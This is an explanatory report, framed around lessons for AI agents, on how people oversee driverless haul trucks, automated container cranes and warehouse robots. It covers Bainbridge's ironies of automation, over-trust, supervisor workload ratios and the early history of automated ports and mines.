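# Human oversight in autonomous mines, ports and warehouses, and what it shows for AI agents

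## What people still do when machines drive themselves

Driverless machines move loads in open-pit mines, container ports and warehouses, mostly on private ground where the owner decides who may enter. People still plan routes, repair equipment, handle goods and watch the machines from control rooms. These industries have long faced the question of how well a person can supervise a machine that needs help only now and then. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, for example to run code.

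A driverless haul truck in an open-pit mine repeats a short cycle. It drives to the loading point, waits while an excavator fills its tray, drives to the dump and tips the load (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, *World Safety Journal*, 2022). A mine controller runs the fleet from a control room and gives the trucks their assignments. A builder draws and updates the virtual map of roads and work areas that the trucks follow. People and crewed vehicles may enter the trucks' autonomous zone only under set rules. Screens in the crewed vehicles show each truck's permission line, the stretch of road that the control system has reserved for it. According to Komatsu's *Autonomous Haulage System*, the Japanese manufacturer began trials in 2005 at a mine in Chile owned by the copper company Codelco. It started commercial service with Codelco in January 2008, and Australia followed the same year.

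Container ports began automating earlier. On 25 June 1993, ECT, a terminal company in Rotterdam, opened what it calls the world's first automated terminal. Driverless vehicles carried containers along the quay, and automated stacking cranes lifted them in and out of the storage stack between the quay and the road or railway. Few automated stacking cranes worked entirely without people. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, distinguishes fully automated equipment from semi-automated equipment, where a person in the cab or at a remote desk guides the container through the final inches.

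Mobile warehouse robots came into large-scale use more recently than the other machines. The best-known type is a low wheeled vehicle that drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a station, where a person takes out the items a customer ordered. Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which designed it, in 2012, and large fleets came into use in the years after.

### Oversight and other residual work

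Residual work is all the work people still do after a company automates a task. One part of it is oversight, which means watching a machine, authorising what it does, correcting it and stopping it. The rest includes maintenance, picking goods from shelves and securing containers on ships.

Oversight and other residual work can be closely related. In an example from Pascoe and colleagues, a driverless truck cannot tip its load because material is blocking the dump point. The controller who sends it to another dump point is overseeing the truck, while the dozer driver who clears the heap is doing other residual work. In a warehouse, the worker who halts the robots so that a colleague can fetch a fallen box is overseeing them, while the picker at the station is doing other residual work. The distinction is harder to draw in ports. An operator who steers every container onto a lorry from a remote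 desk is mostly driving a crane. The operator becomes an overseer once the crane can land containers itself and alerts the operator only when it fails.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly, as supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system. It excludes monitoring the system's performance and making engineering decisions about it. That exclusion is hard to maintain in a control room, where the person who notices a truck behaving oddly often also has to stop it.

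Job counts usually don't separate supervising automated machines from other work. ECT reports that a crane team at its automated terminal had three people where a conventional terminal had eight, but the three rotated between the crane, the ship and the control room, so the figure doesn't show how much time anyone spent watching machines. *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, assumes that a conventional gang includes eight tractor drivers, four people directing traffic under the cranes, two crane operators and a signalman, none of whom supervises an automated machine. A port could cut most of these jobs without reducing oversight. It could also halve its control room staff while hiring mechanics, and report steady employment. Better figures are scarce. GAO searched for studies of port automation published since 2018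 and found too few to draw broad conclusions about its effects.

### The forms oversight takes

Human oversight is most demanding when a person must approve each action before it happens. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose keeping this for high-risk operations, where a person makes the final decision. At moderate risk, the machine would propose actions and a person would supervise, while routine actions would be left to the machine. This works best where someone can sort actions by risk in advance, which is hard in a mine because rain can make a routine descent dangerous within minutes. Approval also takes time. On the truck side of many terminals, people went beyond approving moves and completed every one themselves, and TMEIC's *The Need for Landside Automation* (2018) lists waiting for a free operator among the causes of delay. TMEIC sells crane automation and had an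 interest in saying so, but needing an operator for every move does lead to such delays.

A person can instead watch the machine act and intervene when needed. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the US workplace-safety research institute NIOSH, describes semi-automated bulldozers at an Australian coal mine. Operators start training with two dozers and progress to supervising as many as four at once, using video and views of each dozer's position.

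Exception handling starts with the machine, which stops or requests a person when it cannot resolve a situation by its own rules. ABB, which makes crane control systems, says one operator can supervise around 25 stacking cranes because remote work on them has become mostly exception handling. For the large cranes that unload ships, it gives one operator per crane because so much of that job still requires manual control. Manufacturers disagree about how much of the work can be automated. Konecranes' *Remote Operating Station (ROS)* states that people must load and unload trucks for safety reasons, while ABB's *Next level remote operations* describes cranes that place containers on a road chassis automatically.

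People also review events after they happen. In January 2018, replayed data from a driverless haul truck in Western Australia revealed a near miss that the driver of the other vehicle had never reported. Reviewers can find what nobody saw at the time and give a mine reason to change its rules. Most control rooms combine several of these forms of oversight, and a mine controller may switch between them within a few minutes.

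### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong in such jobs. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She starts with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible. Operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has planned as a job.

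The main job left to people is taking over when the automation fails. This requires manual skill, which fades without use, so a veteran who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people build up by acting and seeing the result, and which classroom teaching replaces poorly. Finally, operators need a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get this, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time. The task is also likely to be harder than anything in normal running, because something has already gone wrong.

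Monitoring is also difficult because the company installed the computer to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. A person therefore cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

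At one underground mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick studied, people reported that they had lost manual drilling skill because of automation, yet the automated drills still needed manual operation in difficult ground. At another, which ran its underground trains from a control room on the surface, new operators struggled to understand the equipment below, and there was concern about what would happen when current staff retired. Bainbridge had warned that the first generation of supervisors would rely on skills learned by hand, which the next generation would lack. The evidence from the mines consists of interviews and site visits, and nobody tested the operators' skill before and after automation.

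Bainbridge's argument applies less to a machine that can simply stop. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and her hardest cases are machines, such as aircraft in flight, for which it is neither. A haul truck can usually make a safe stop, which normally means coming to a standstill with its brakes on without causing harm, so people have to take over in a hurry less often. They may still have to when braking is the wrong move. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, doubt that emergency braking was the best response for trucks already sliding on wet roads. Someone must also find out why the truck stopped and get it going again.

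Bainbridge also acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe job rotation as another remedy. Coal miners keep up their underground knowledge by alternating between the surface control room and the coal face, though further automation will reduce the chances to rotate. Barry Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation* that the problems Bainbridge raised remained unsolved. His evidence included accidents that had happened since she wrote.

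### Over-trust and loss of attention

Over-trust is confidence in a machine beyond what its abilities justify, which leads people to take less care. The near miss of January 2018 is probably an example. A haul truck was slowing to turn right at an intersection, and its permission line showed the turn. A light vehicle coming from the opposite direction failed to give way. The truck braked to a stop, and the light vehicle passed less than ten metres in front of it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick find it hard to believe that the driver failed to notice a haul truck at that distance, and think it more likely that the driver counted on it to stop. They infer this from the driver's behaviour, and the replay would look the same if the driver had never looked. If they are right, the driver took less care because the truck had a good record, and on a wet road the same manoeuvre could have killed someone.

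In a control room, over-trust takes the form of what psychologists call automation bias. Sterz and colleagues describe people accepting a system's output instead of looking for themselves, and so missing its errors. Operators can also distrust automation too much. Bainbridge knew of a plant where they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

Loss of attention is a separate problem that can also affect people who understand the machine's limits. Drawing on Norman Mackworth's 1950 studies of people watching for rare signals, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms are the usual answer, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log is of limited help, because they can write down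 numbers without taking them in. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automated one.

Recent studies of vehicle supervision repeat this concern but do not always test it. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that people's attention drifts during long routine monitoring and that a rare hazard then requires sudden effort. Their experiment compared ways of presenting information to 18 participants, who watched simulated vehicles and drones in trials where the hazard zone began after about ten seconds. It could not measure a decline in attention over hours. The half-hour limit also applies to watching a quiet screen, whereas mine controllers more often complain of too many demands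 at once, which can make them miss something for a different reason.

### How to tell erosion from better machines

Oversight erodes when, over time, it has fewer people, less time per decision or less authority to stop machines, without a matching fall in the need for it. Three measures can help detect this. Machines per supervisor is the number of machines one person oversees at once. Time per exception is how long that person can give to each call for help. Authority to slow or stop covers who may slow or stop the machines, whether they must ask first, and what happens to them afterwards. Formal authority is not enough. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the supervisor's decisions by default.

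| Measure | Change that would show erosion | Change that would show only better machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machines per supervisor | The number rises while each machine needs help as often as before | The number rises in step with a fall in calls for help per machine |
| Time per exception | Time shrinks, and late or wrong answers increase | Time shrinks because the problems are simpler or the display shows the cause, and errors do not increase |
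| Authority to slow or stop | Supervisors need new permission, or managers overrule or punish stops | People order fewer stops under unchanged rules because fewer situations call for one |

Suppose one person oversees ten cranes and each needs help six times an hour. That person gets sixty calls an hour and has one minute for each. If better software cuts the rate to two calls per crane an hour, the same person can oversee thirty cranes and still have a minute per call. If the owner assigns thirty cranes without that improvement, the person has only twenty seconds per call. Both cases have the same ratio of cranes to people, so readers can conclude very little from a published ratio alone. They also need to know how often equipment requires human intervention to finish its work, which Railway Age's *The Next Phase of Rail Intermodal Yard Automation* calls the degree of automation.

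Even that figure can mislead, because a machine raises an exception only for trouble it can recognise. Pascoe and colleagues report that driverless trucks could not identify a wet road, so supervisors set speed limits on the routes. A truck that slides without warning is not counted as an exception. Haight and Burgess-Limerick list two separate risks: more machines per person, and fewer people on site to notice something abnormal. A drop in exceptions may mean that the machines improved or that an engineer set them to report fewer problems. Slides, collisions and near misses found on replay can help show which happened.

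Accident rates also need the right baseline. Haight and Burgess-Limerick put the collision risk of driverless haulage at roughly a tenth of that of crewed haulage, which is strong evidence that the change made mines safer overall. But a gain that large could hide the effect of later cuts to control-room staff. Comparing earlier and later driverless years at the same site would reveal more, provided the numbers of trucks and controllers and the rate of exceptions are known.

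## The first automated container terminals, 1993 to 2007

Ports ran driverless fleets about fifteen years before mines did. The engineers who designed the first automated terminals made supervision manageable mainly by keeping people away from the machines, so there were fewer exceptions to handle. This worked well in the storage yard, but people still did much of the work by hand at ships and road trucks, which the terminal did not control.

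### Rotterdam, Hamburg and Brisbane

ECT started exploring automation in 1983 to cope with uneven traffic, rising wages and growing volumes. In April 1988 it signed a contract to build an automated terminal within five years for its largest customer, the American shipping line Sea-Land. Driverless container vehicles did not exist yet, so ECT began that summer with one vehicle and one stacking crane on a test site. Project manager Joan Rijsenbrij recalled in an interview with ECT that the company had to reject the first vehicle because its positioning was too imprecise. By the time ECT replaced its ten-year-old control software, the Delta terminal had more than 180 driverless vehicles and more than 90 automated stacking cranes, according to Cranes Today.

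In Hamburg, the port company HHLA chose a similar combination of machines for its new Altenwerder terminal in spring 1999 and handled the first container ship there on 25 June 2002. Its planners had visited Rotterdam several times, and one of them, Martin Schubring, said in HHLA's 2022 interview *The technology didn’t even exist back then!* that ECT had "really learnt the hard way". The Rotterdam vehicles kept to a track and had to queue, while Altenwerder's steered by transponders, small radio markers in the ground, and could follow many different routes between them. HHLA looked at 33 software suppliers, found none whose product could run such a terminal, and wrote its own control system. In an early 24-hour test with a ship, the terminal moved only 48 containers. Schubring said that moving that many in a single hour would have been close to a world record.

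Patrick, an Australian terminal operator, chose a different machine for Brisbane, the straddle carrier. It stands over a container on tall legs, lifts it and drives away with it, so the same machine can carry and stack containers. Research began in 1996, according to Forkliftaction's *Patrick introduces world-first AutoStrad* (2005). Patrick developed the driverless version with robotics researchers at the University of Sydney. It started with five converted machines and worked its first commercial ship with the system on the midnight shift into 24 September 2002 (DCN, 2022). On 1 December 2005 it opened three berths with 14 straddle carriers that Kalmar had built for driverless work, according to Kalmar's parent company, Cargotec (2005). Two years later there were 18, and *An autonomous straddle carrier for movement of shipping containers* (Durrant-Whyte, Pagac and colleagues, 2007) reported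 that the system had operated continuously for two years.

### A container's path from ship to truck

At Altenwerder in the mid-2000s, crane drivers in cabs lifted containers off the ships. Lorenz explained in *Altenwerder setting the future pattern with state-of-the-art container terminal* that HHLA kept drivers for this step because a ship never lies quite still, and an experienced driver could compensate for its movement and work faster than a computer. HHLA was also unwilling to leave safety during this step to a computer.

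The driver set the container on a platform partway up the crane. Workers called lashers removed the twistlocks, the metal fittings that lock stacked containers together, and the container's number was checked again. The lashers fitted twistlocks to containers going onto a ship. People usually work on the ship as well. ABB describes a deckman who manages the lashing crew, confirms that they have finished, and guides the crane operator when a load is unusually tall or something is wrong.

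Machines moved the container from the platform into storage, and no person had to act unless something went wrong. A second trolley on the same crane picked up the container and lowered it onto a driverless vehicle, which drove to one of 23 storage blocks. Each block had two stacking cranes of different heights, so that one could pass over the other.

When a truck came to collect the container, the stacking crane brought the container to the landward end of the block. Someone in the control centre then took over again and lowered it onto the truck using a joystick and cameras. Stahlbock and Voß (2010), in *Efficiency considerations for sequencing and scheduling of double-rail-mounted gantry cranes*, confirm that the terminal kept only these last few metres under manual control, for safety.

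The other two terminals also relied on people at the truck. At ECT in Rotterdam, straddle carriers shuttled between the automatic stacking cranes and the trucks, according to Marine Link's *Liebherr Delivers Seven Straddle Carriers in Rotterdam* (2013). In Brisbane, the truck driver backed onto a marked grid, got out and closed a gate. The straddle carrier could only then enter through another gate, and a person took control of it by joystick. According to Cargotec's *straddle carrier terminal opens in Brisbane*, this was the only place in the terminal where people took control of the machines.

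Patrick took almost twenty years to automate that step. Kalmar's *Automated truck handling* (2023) describes a system that measures each truck's outline and position, finds the free places on it, and uses cameras on the straddle carrier to set the container down. Inside the yard, the terminal chooses the vehicles and knows where they are, but road trucks come in many shapes, their drivers park them by hand, and a mistake can hurt someone who doesn't work at the terminal.

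Most of these people were moving or securing containers. People oversaw the machines mainly from the control desk, when one stopped and someone had to find out why. The cause could be difficult to find. While workers were adding transponders at Altenwerder, rain kept them from sealing about 150 of the transponder holes. Crows pulled the transponders out and dropped them around the site. A vehicle that should have reached transponder 20 would detect number 245 instead and stop, which was the right response to a position that made no sense. It took people about two days to work out why.

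In Rotterdam, some vehicles stopped when a seagull crossed in front of them because their sensors could not distinguish it from a person. Engineers solved this by delaying the stop signal by a few milliseconds. A delay that short adds only centimetres to the stopping distance, but the fix is an early example of engineers reducing the number of exceptions by making a machine less sensitive.

### Fences, stops and the control desk

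Cargotec described the Brisbane terminal as "a total exclusion zone". Even for routine inspections of refrigerated containers, people and straddle carriers could not be in that part of the yard at the same time. ICT Group's *Process Control System for Automated Container Terminals*, a supplier's account of the Rotterdam type of terminal, describes the same separation. People drive the machines that load trucks, and no other traffic may enter the areas where driverless machines work.

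The control desk in ICT Group's system shows a live map and a list of alarms and exceptions. The software recalculates the vehicles' routes every two seconds, and operators can close an area to the vehicles or change which crane has priority. Staff can also stop the machines with buttons around the site or from many of the computers. Depending on the area, a button stops either the machines nearby or all of them. According to UST Media, a supervisor at a driverless straddle-carrier terminal can draw a virtual fence around a broken-down machine so that the others keep clear and technicians can reach it. If the machine can still move, the supervisor can drive it to the workshop by remote control.

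People still have to enter the fenced area, mostly for maintenance. In the strictest design, they may enter only after everything there has stopped, as at an automated straddle-carrier terminal described in Transport and Logistics ME's *When you Consider Automation, Keep it Simple*. APM Terminals' *Safe operation* describes a refinement at a terminal in Rotterdam, where the control system closes part of the fenced area to vehicles while someone works there. A later update allowed it to close a smaller part, so more of the terminal can keep running. But a smaller closed part leaves less room for error if a person strays or a vehicle miscalculates its position.

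Separation greatly reduces the variety of exceptions. A driverless vehicle that shares a road with crewed trucks must handle drivers who turn late, park badly or ignore a sign. Behind a fence, an unexpected object is nearly always a fault or something that has fallen, and stopping is nearly always a suitable response. According to Transport and Logistics ME's white paper, separation also makes it much easier to prove the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate. Vehicles can also work with fewer sensors, and ECT's later vehicles have fewer than its first. Wind can still topple a stack or shake goods out of a container inside the fence, so the straddle carriers that UST Media describes have laser sensors at each corner.

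Schubring said in 2022 that Altenwerder had never had a fatal or really serious accident. Twenty years without one is a long time for a busy port, but this is the company's own account, and it does not show how much of the record is due to the fence rather than to good training or slow vehicles.

The fence makes ordinary work inside it harder. For years Altenwerder had to keep roadways clear through its storage blocks so that technicians could reach refrigerated containers. In 2016 it opened five access tunnels and gained storage space equal to a quarter of a block, according to PortNews' *New tunnels for reefer container maintenance put into operation* (2016). Adding a fence to an existing terminal is a larger problem. According to Kalmar's *Safety first in mixed-traffic operations* (2019), these terminals rarely have spare land, and building fences and gates disrupts their operations. Transport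 and Logistics ME's white paper estimates that separating road trucks from driverless ones at a terminal handling a million standard containers a year could require 33 million euros of additional vehicles and cranes, before any savings.

A terminal without drivers also depends on its central systems. Soon after Altenwerder opened, someone connected a coffee machine to the same circuit as the control room's monitoring panel. It blew a fuse, the panel lost power, and the whole terminal stopped. This was a common-cause stop, in which many machines halt at once for a single reason. In Hughes's *Off the dock*, Thomas Rucker, who ran operations at a terminal in Panama, made the same point about lost data connections. When software fails at a manual terminal, drivers can carry on more slowly by radio, but when an automated crane loses its connection, "you are at full stop". The machines stop safely,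 but nobody in the yard can keep containers moving while the control room looks for the fault.

Because of these costs, manufacturers want driverless and crewed vehicles to share the same roads. In 2019 Kalmar called this the trend but said the industry was "not quite there yet". The Chinese Ministry of Transport's guide to automated terminals already allows for it, defining an automated zone as one with either physical isolation or other safety controls. In Port Technology International's *Port Automation Horizons* (2025), specialists from the consultancy Portwise found that autonomous vehicles were still not fully deployed in daily terminal operations. Driverless mines admitted crewed vehicles from the start, so they had to deal with many of the exceptions that these terminals had been designed to avoid.

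### Why the yard needs fewer people than the quay

A stacking crane runs on rails above a block of numbered container positions. The block that Stahlbock and Voß modelled on Altenwerder had ten rows, 37 bays and four layers. The control system has a record of what is in each position because its own cranes put it there, and driverless vehicles wait in reserved lanes at the waterside end. The crane repeats a few fixed sequences of going to a container, picking it up, carrying it and putting it down. The truck end was the main exception until manufacturers such as ABB automated the landing of containers there too.

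Full automation of ship-to-shore cranes has proved hard. The crane reaches over a ship that moves with the water and that another company has loaded, and there are lashings to release, hatch covers to lift off and oversized cargo to handle. According to TBA Group, an engineering director at the port company DP World said in 2017 that full automation was performing "far below expectations" on these cranes. Terminals have moved the operator more than they have changed the job. APM Terminals' Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam, which opened in 2015, was the first terminal to run ship-to-shore cranes by remote control, according to Schuler (2015), and by 2018 ABB counted more than 100 such remote-controlled cranes worldwide. HHLA reported that Altenwerder took delivery of its first cranes without cabs in December 2024. ABB says there is still usually one operator for each remote-controlled crane.

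### How many cranes one person can oversee

ABB's figure of about 25 stacking cranes per operator is a manufacturer's claim about what its equipment makes possible. ABB adds that the number is lower where a terminal keeps parts of the process manual, and its head of ports sales told Hughes "up to 25", so it is a maximum. The truck handover determines whether such a ratio is feasible. A typical stacking crane can serve an estimated ten or so trucks an hour, according to Transport and Logistics ME's white paper. If a person had to land every container, 25 cranes at that pace would need 250 landings an hour, or one every 14 seconds. At that rate, nobody could have overseen 25 cranes at the early Altenwerder in busy periods.

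The design later led to arrangements like the one at Long Beach Container Terminal in California. Eric Gonzales, an operator there, said that he and his colleagues were working three desks and "babysitting 32 cranes", in an ABB video described in Port Technology International's *Watch ABB's Final #RemoteCraneOperators Video*. That is about eleven cranes per desk, less than half of ABB's figure, but Gonzales still called it "quite a big number". The operators also helped with ships, trains and truck drivers. ABB had no obvious reason to make the ratio look low in its own video, but Gonzales did not say how often the cranes needed help.

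In TBA Group's *Human Machine Interfaces* (2019), Yvo Saanen and Azadeh Shirzad reported that automated terminals rely heavily on process controllers, the control-room staff who keep the driverless machines running and step in when a crane or vehicle needs help. The control systems supported them poorly. Information about a single problem was spread over several systems, and the screens were full of information irrelevant to their job. Saanen and Shirzad called the work stressful and tiring, and said it took "mastermind skills".

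They offered no measurements, and TBA Group sells terminal software, including the display they proposed as a remedy. But Saanen had advised more than 200 terminals, and the criticism covered the kind of product TBA itself sells. Their proposed alert shows what has happened, when it was reported, what will follow and how to resolve it, where possible with a button that does so. If they are right about existing systems, controllers spend part of their time on each exception finding out what is wrong. Better displays could then let one person oversee more machines, even if the machines failed as often as before.

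Manufacturers have concentrated on a different source of capacity, operators' idle time. Hughes reports that as much as a fifth of a yard crane operator's day is idle in a manual operation, and that remote desks can put that time to use. But operators who handle exceptions also need idle time to cope when several cranes need help at once. Thomas Gylling of Konecranes conceded to Hughes that removing all of it could put operators under more stress. ABB's answer was to schedule enough breaks, since a colleague can easily take over the cranes. If each operator had 25 cranes, the colleague would have 50 during the break.

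## The first driverless mine trucks, 2008 to 2013

Engineers began developing driverless haul trucks in the mid-1990s, and the trucks entered commercial service in 2008. Mines could not copy the ports' fenced yards because an open pit changes shape as people dig it, and graders, water carts and bulldozers have to maintain its roads while the trucks are running. Mining companies therefore needed rules and equipment that let people work beside the trucks.

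*Autonomous and remote operation technologies in Australian mining* (McNab and Garcia-Vasquez, 2011) describes Codelco's Gabriela Mistral, in northern Chile, as the first mine in the world to run only driverless Komatsu trucks. Rio Tinto set up a trial at West Angelas, an iron ore mine in Australia's remote Pilbara region. McNab and Garcia-Vasquez date the trial to 2008, while Rio Tinto's timeline (2014) starts the truck project in 2007 and puts a Pilbara pit trial in 2009 and 2010. In November 2011, Rio Tinto announced that it would have 150 driverless trucks by 2015, about 40% of its fleet. Its competitor Fortescue had signed an agreement with Caterpillar that July and planned to start with 12 trucks in 2012.

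### What the companies expected

Rio Tinto's most pressing reason for automating was a shortage of workers. Its head of innovation said in 2008 that the iron ore business had at least 600 unfilled jobs at any time. Chief executive Tom Albanese said automation would address the "escalating costs associated with basing employees at remote sites". The company had to fly many of these employees in, house them and pay them enough to come.

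Companies also expected fewer deaths. Vehicle incidents caused 35% of deaths in Australian mining in the three years to 2009, more than any other type of accident, and a driverless truck has nobody in the cab who could be hurt. Companies expected steadier production too, because driverless trucks do not stop for meal breaks or shift changes and keep to consistent speeds, which also saves fuel. People in the industry told McNab and Garcia-Vasquez that share prices might also have played a part in companies' enthusiasm for automation, since it made mining look less like a low-tech business.

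Haight and Burgess-Limerick concluded in 2023 that the industry appeared to have achieved the expected savings, productivity gains and reductions in risk.

### How many jobs would go

Forecasts of job losses varied widely. Truck driving was the largest occupation at big open-pit mines, so automating it would affect the most people. Industry representatives told McNab and Garcia-Vasquez that a mine adopting large-scale automation might halve its jobs in the pit and cut its total workforce by 30 to 40%. Two other researchers, Bellamy and Pravica, estimated a 75% cut at BHP's Mount Keith nickel mine if the whole truck fleet became driverless. The mining company Newmont spoke of a "peopleless pit" at its Boddington gold mine. But a Rio Tinto manager said there would probably be more people in the mines than before, because the machines still needed observing and supervising.

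Some of these forecasts concern a single mine and others a growing industry, so they conflict less than they seem to. A mine could lose a third of its jobs while its owner opened new pits and hired more people overall. McNab and Garcia-Vasquez expected automation in Australia to slow the growth of mining jobs in the short to medium term, but not to reduce their number. They relied on official projections that mining would need about 21,000 more machine operators and drivers between 2008 and 2015, but did not know whether those projections already accounted for automation.

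The national decline seems to have come late. In 2026, the trade magazine MINE reported that an industry skills body projected the number of truck drivers in Australia would fall by more than 10% by 2028. That is far below the early estimates for individual mines, though a national figure is not directly comparable with them.

The new jobs often required different skills and were in different places. McNab and Garcia-Vasquez cite an estimate, which its makers called conservative, that 1,500 qualified automation support staff would be needed nationally over 15 years, and they expected many of the new roles to be in state capitals. Rio Tinto's operations centre in Perth, which opened in June 2010, had about 200 controllers and schedulers, but they ran railways, ports and other infrastructure, so that figure is weak evidence of how many people supervised trucks.

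Moving jobs to the city could help people who were unable to live at a mine or fly to one, but hurt people in remote communities with few other employers. At one Australian mine, half the Indigenous employees had semi-skilled jobs such as truck driving. The Construction, Forestry, Mining and Energy Union raised concerns about jobs and the safety of driverless vehicles.

None of these forecasts included a separate figure for oversight. The Rio Tinto manager came closest by naming supervision as a reason for people to stay.

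### How the system runs a truck

A driverless truck can use only the roads on its virtual map. A builder makes the map from survey data, and someone then releases each new road for use in the control system. The builder has to keep updating the map as excavators dig forward and dumps fill up. If the map no longer matches the ground, every truck using that part of it has the same wrong information.

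The mine controller assigns the truck to an excavator and a dump, though software handles routine assignments. The control system then extends the truck's permission line as the truck advances, and does not give the same stretch of road to two driverless trucks at once. When another truck is in the way, the line stops short of it, and the truck behind waits at the end of its line.

The truck uses high-precision satellite positioning to follow its lane. If it drifts, it first tries to correct its path. Incident summaries collected by Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a truck braking moderately when its rear wheels lost grip, then braking as hard as it could once it left its programmed path.

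Reserving road space prevents conflicts only between vehicles whose positions the system knows, so it does not protect a truck from a rock that has fallen from another truck's tray. To detect obstacles like this, trucks carry sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the sensors did not work well in reverse. This is a serious gap because trucks back into position to be loaded and to dump.

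When the sensors detect something in the lane, the truck brakes and waits for help. It can't steer around the object, as a human driver might, because it is not allowed to leave its lane. The trucks behind it must also stay in the lane. After one truck stopped on a ramp in 2018, the others could pass only because the mine had created a single lane around it.

A truck also stops if it loses its connection to the control system, since it can no longer receive permission to continue or an order to halt. A network failure can therefore stop a whole fleet at once, as the blown fuse did at Altenwerder. People can also stop all the trucks deliberately. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck and one of its tyres exploded. A worker saw it, an emergency call went out, and the mine stopped every driverless truck on site and cleared people from a 400-metre area.

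In 2015, Western Australia's mining regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, published its first code of practice for these systems, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*. Stopping safely was a central principle. The code recommended that a system shut down to a safe condition if part of it fails, and that a driverless mine be at least as safe as a crewed one, even when the machines lose contact with the control system. A safe stop usually meets that standard, except on wet roads. The code appeared seven years after the first commercial trucks, so mine operators and manufacturers worked out the rules themselves for most of the early period. They also helped to write the code.

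### How crewed vehicles share the zone

Most early driverless mines kept crewed haul trucks out of the autonomous zone, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. The mines still had to let in crewed excavators, graders, water carts and light vehicles. Each of these vehicles needed a screen and equipment that sent its position to the control system. A vehicle without the position equipment needed an escort.

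The screen replaces some of the signals that drivers normally give each other. At an intersection, a driver can often tell from another's speed or a wave of the hand who will go first. A driverless truck's only cues are its lights and movement, so the person in the light vehicle checks the screen for the truck's permission line. If the line crosses the intersection, the truck may come through, and the person should give way.

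The control system also projects a safety boundary around the crewed vehicle. If that boundary enters a truck's lane, the truck brakes, even if its own sensors have not yet detected the vehicle. This protects a driver who has misread the screen or not looked at it.

Both protections have limits. A driver has to look away from the road to see the screen, and in one vehicle it was between the front seats, outside the driver's field of view. The boundary does not need the driver's attention, but it helps only if the system has the vehicle's correct position and the truck has enough room to stop. Both limits contributed to collisions and near misses from 2014 onwards.

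The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommended separating driverless trucks from crewed vehicles where possible, and asked mines to consider building separate roads for light vehicles. That would make a mine more like the fenced port yard, but the mine would have more roads to build and maintain. Emergencies are harder to plan for, because an ambulance crew cannot simply drive to an injured person. The department advised that someone from the driverless-truck team brief the crew first and, if necessary, escort them.

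### Where the driver's work went

Besides steering and braking, truck drivers notice when a road is slippery, avoid rocks, and decide what to do when the usual route is blocked. A controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick recalled that a crewed fleet had forty drivers who could think for themselves, whereas one controller and one builder now planned the work of all the trucks. Control room staff, field crews and people in other vehicles now had to make the judgements that drivers used to make.

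*From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2023) describes this change through face-to-face interviews with 25 employees at a Western Australian mine about how their roles had changed and what work remained. The employees described new jobs and changes to old ones, with much less truck driving and more computer work. Their remaining tasks included building virtual models of the mine, clearing detected objects and calling trucks in to load. The study covers a single site and relies on employees' own accounts, so it is good evidence that these tasks exist but cannot show how much time each one takes.

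Building the virtual mine is mostly residual work other than oversight. The builder turns a mine plan into roads that trucks can follow, much as a draughtsman would. The work becomes oversight when the builder releases a road, closes an area or lowers a speed limit, because those decisions control what the trucks may do. Building requires sustained concentration, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that routine requests to enter the site interrupted it.

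When a truck stops for a detected object, someone has to find out what it is. It might be a rock that a bulldozer must push aside, or something harmless. Checking the road and allowing the truck to continue is oversight, while moving the rock is other residual work. A driver in the cab would have checked the road with a glance, but now someone may have to travel across the pit to do it.

This task addresses one of the main hazards of driverless haulage. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) found that the most common hazard for crewed trucks was the driver's awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road, including objects on it. The trucks had not detected some of these objects, and people can clear those only if they happen to see them first.

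Calling trucks in to load is oversight because a person authorises the next movement. The excavator operator usually does this, because they can see whether the loading area is clear. But the operator's main job is digging, which must continue while the next truck approaches. Workers told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that driverless trucks had made the operator's job more demanding, because the trucks arrived so steadily that there were few breaks between loads. A company that counted only control-room staff as overseers would miss this work.

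Recovering a stopped truck involves both oversight and other residual work. A field worker may have to climb into the cab and drive the truck out of the way, and someone has to decide, as a matter of oversight, that it can safely return to driverless operation. Switching between manual and driverless operation can also lead to mode error, a mistake about which mode a machine is in. A person who believes that a truck is under manual control may walk in front of it when it is about to drive off on its own.

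WorkSafe WA (2025), the state's current safety regulator, advises mines to define the conditions in which people can safely approach a truck and to make those conditions recognisable in the field. Someone standing beside a truck therefore needs more than a status on a control-room screen. The regulator also suggests that mines consider moving trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle, which could spare workers from climbing aboard.

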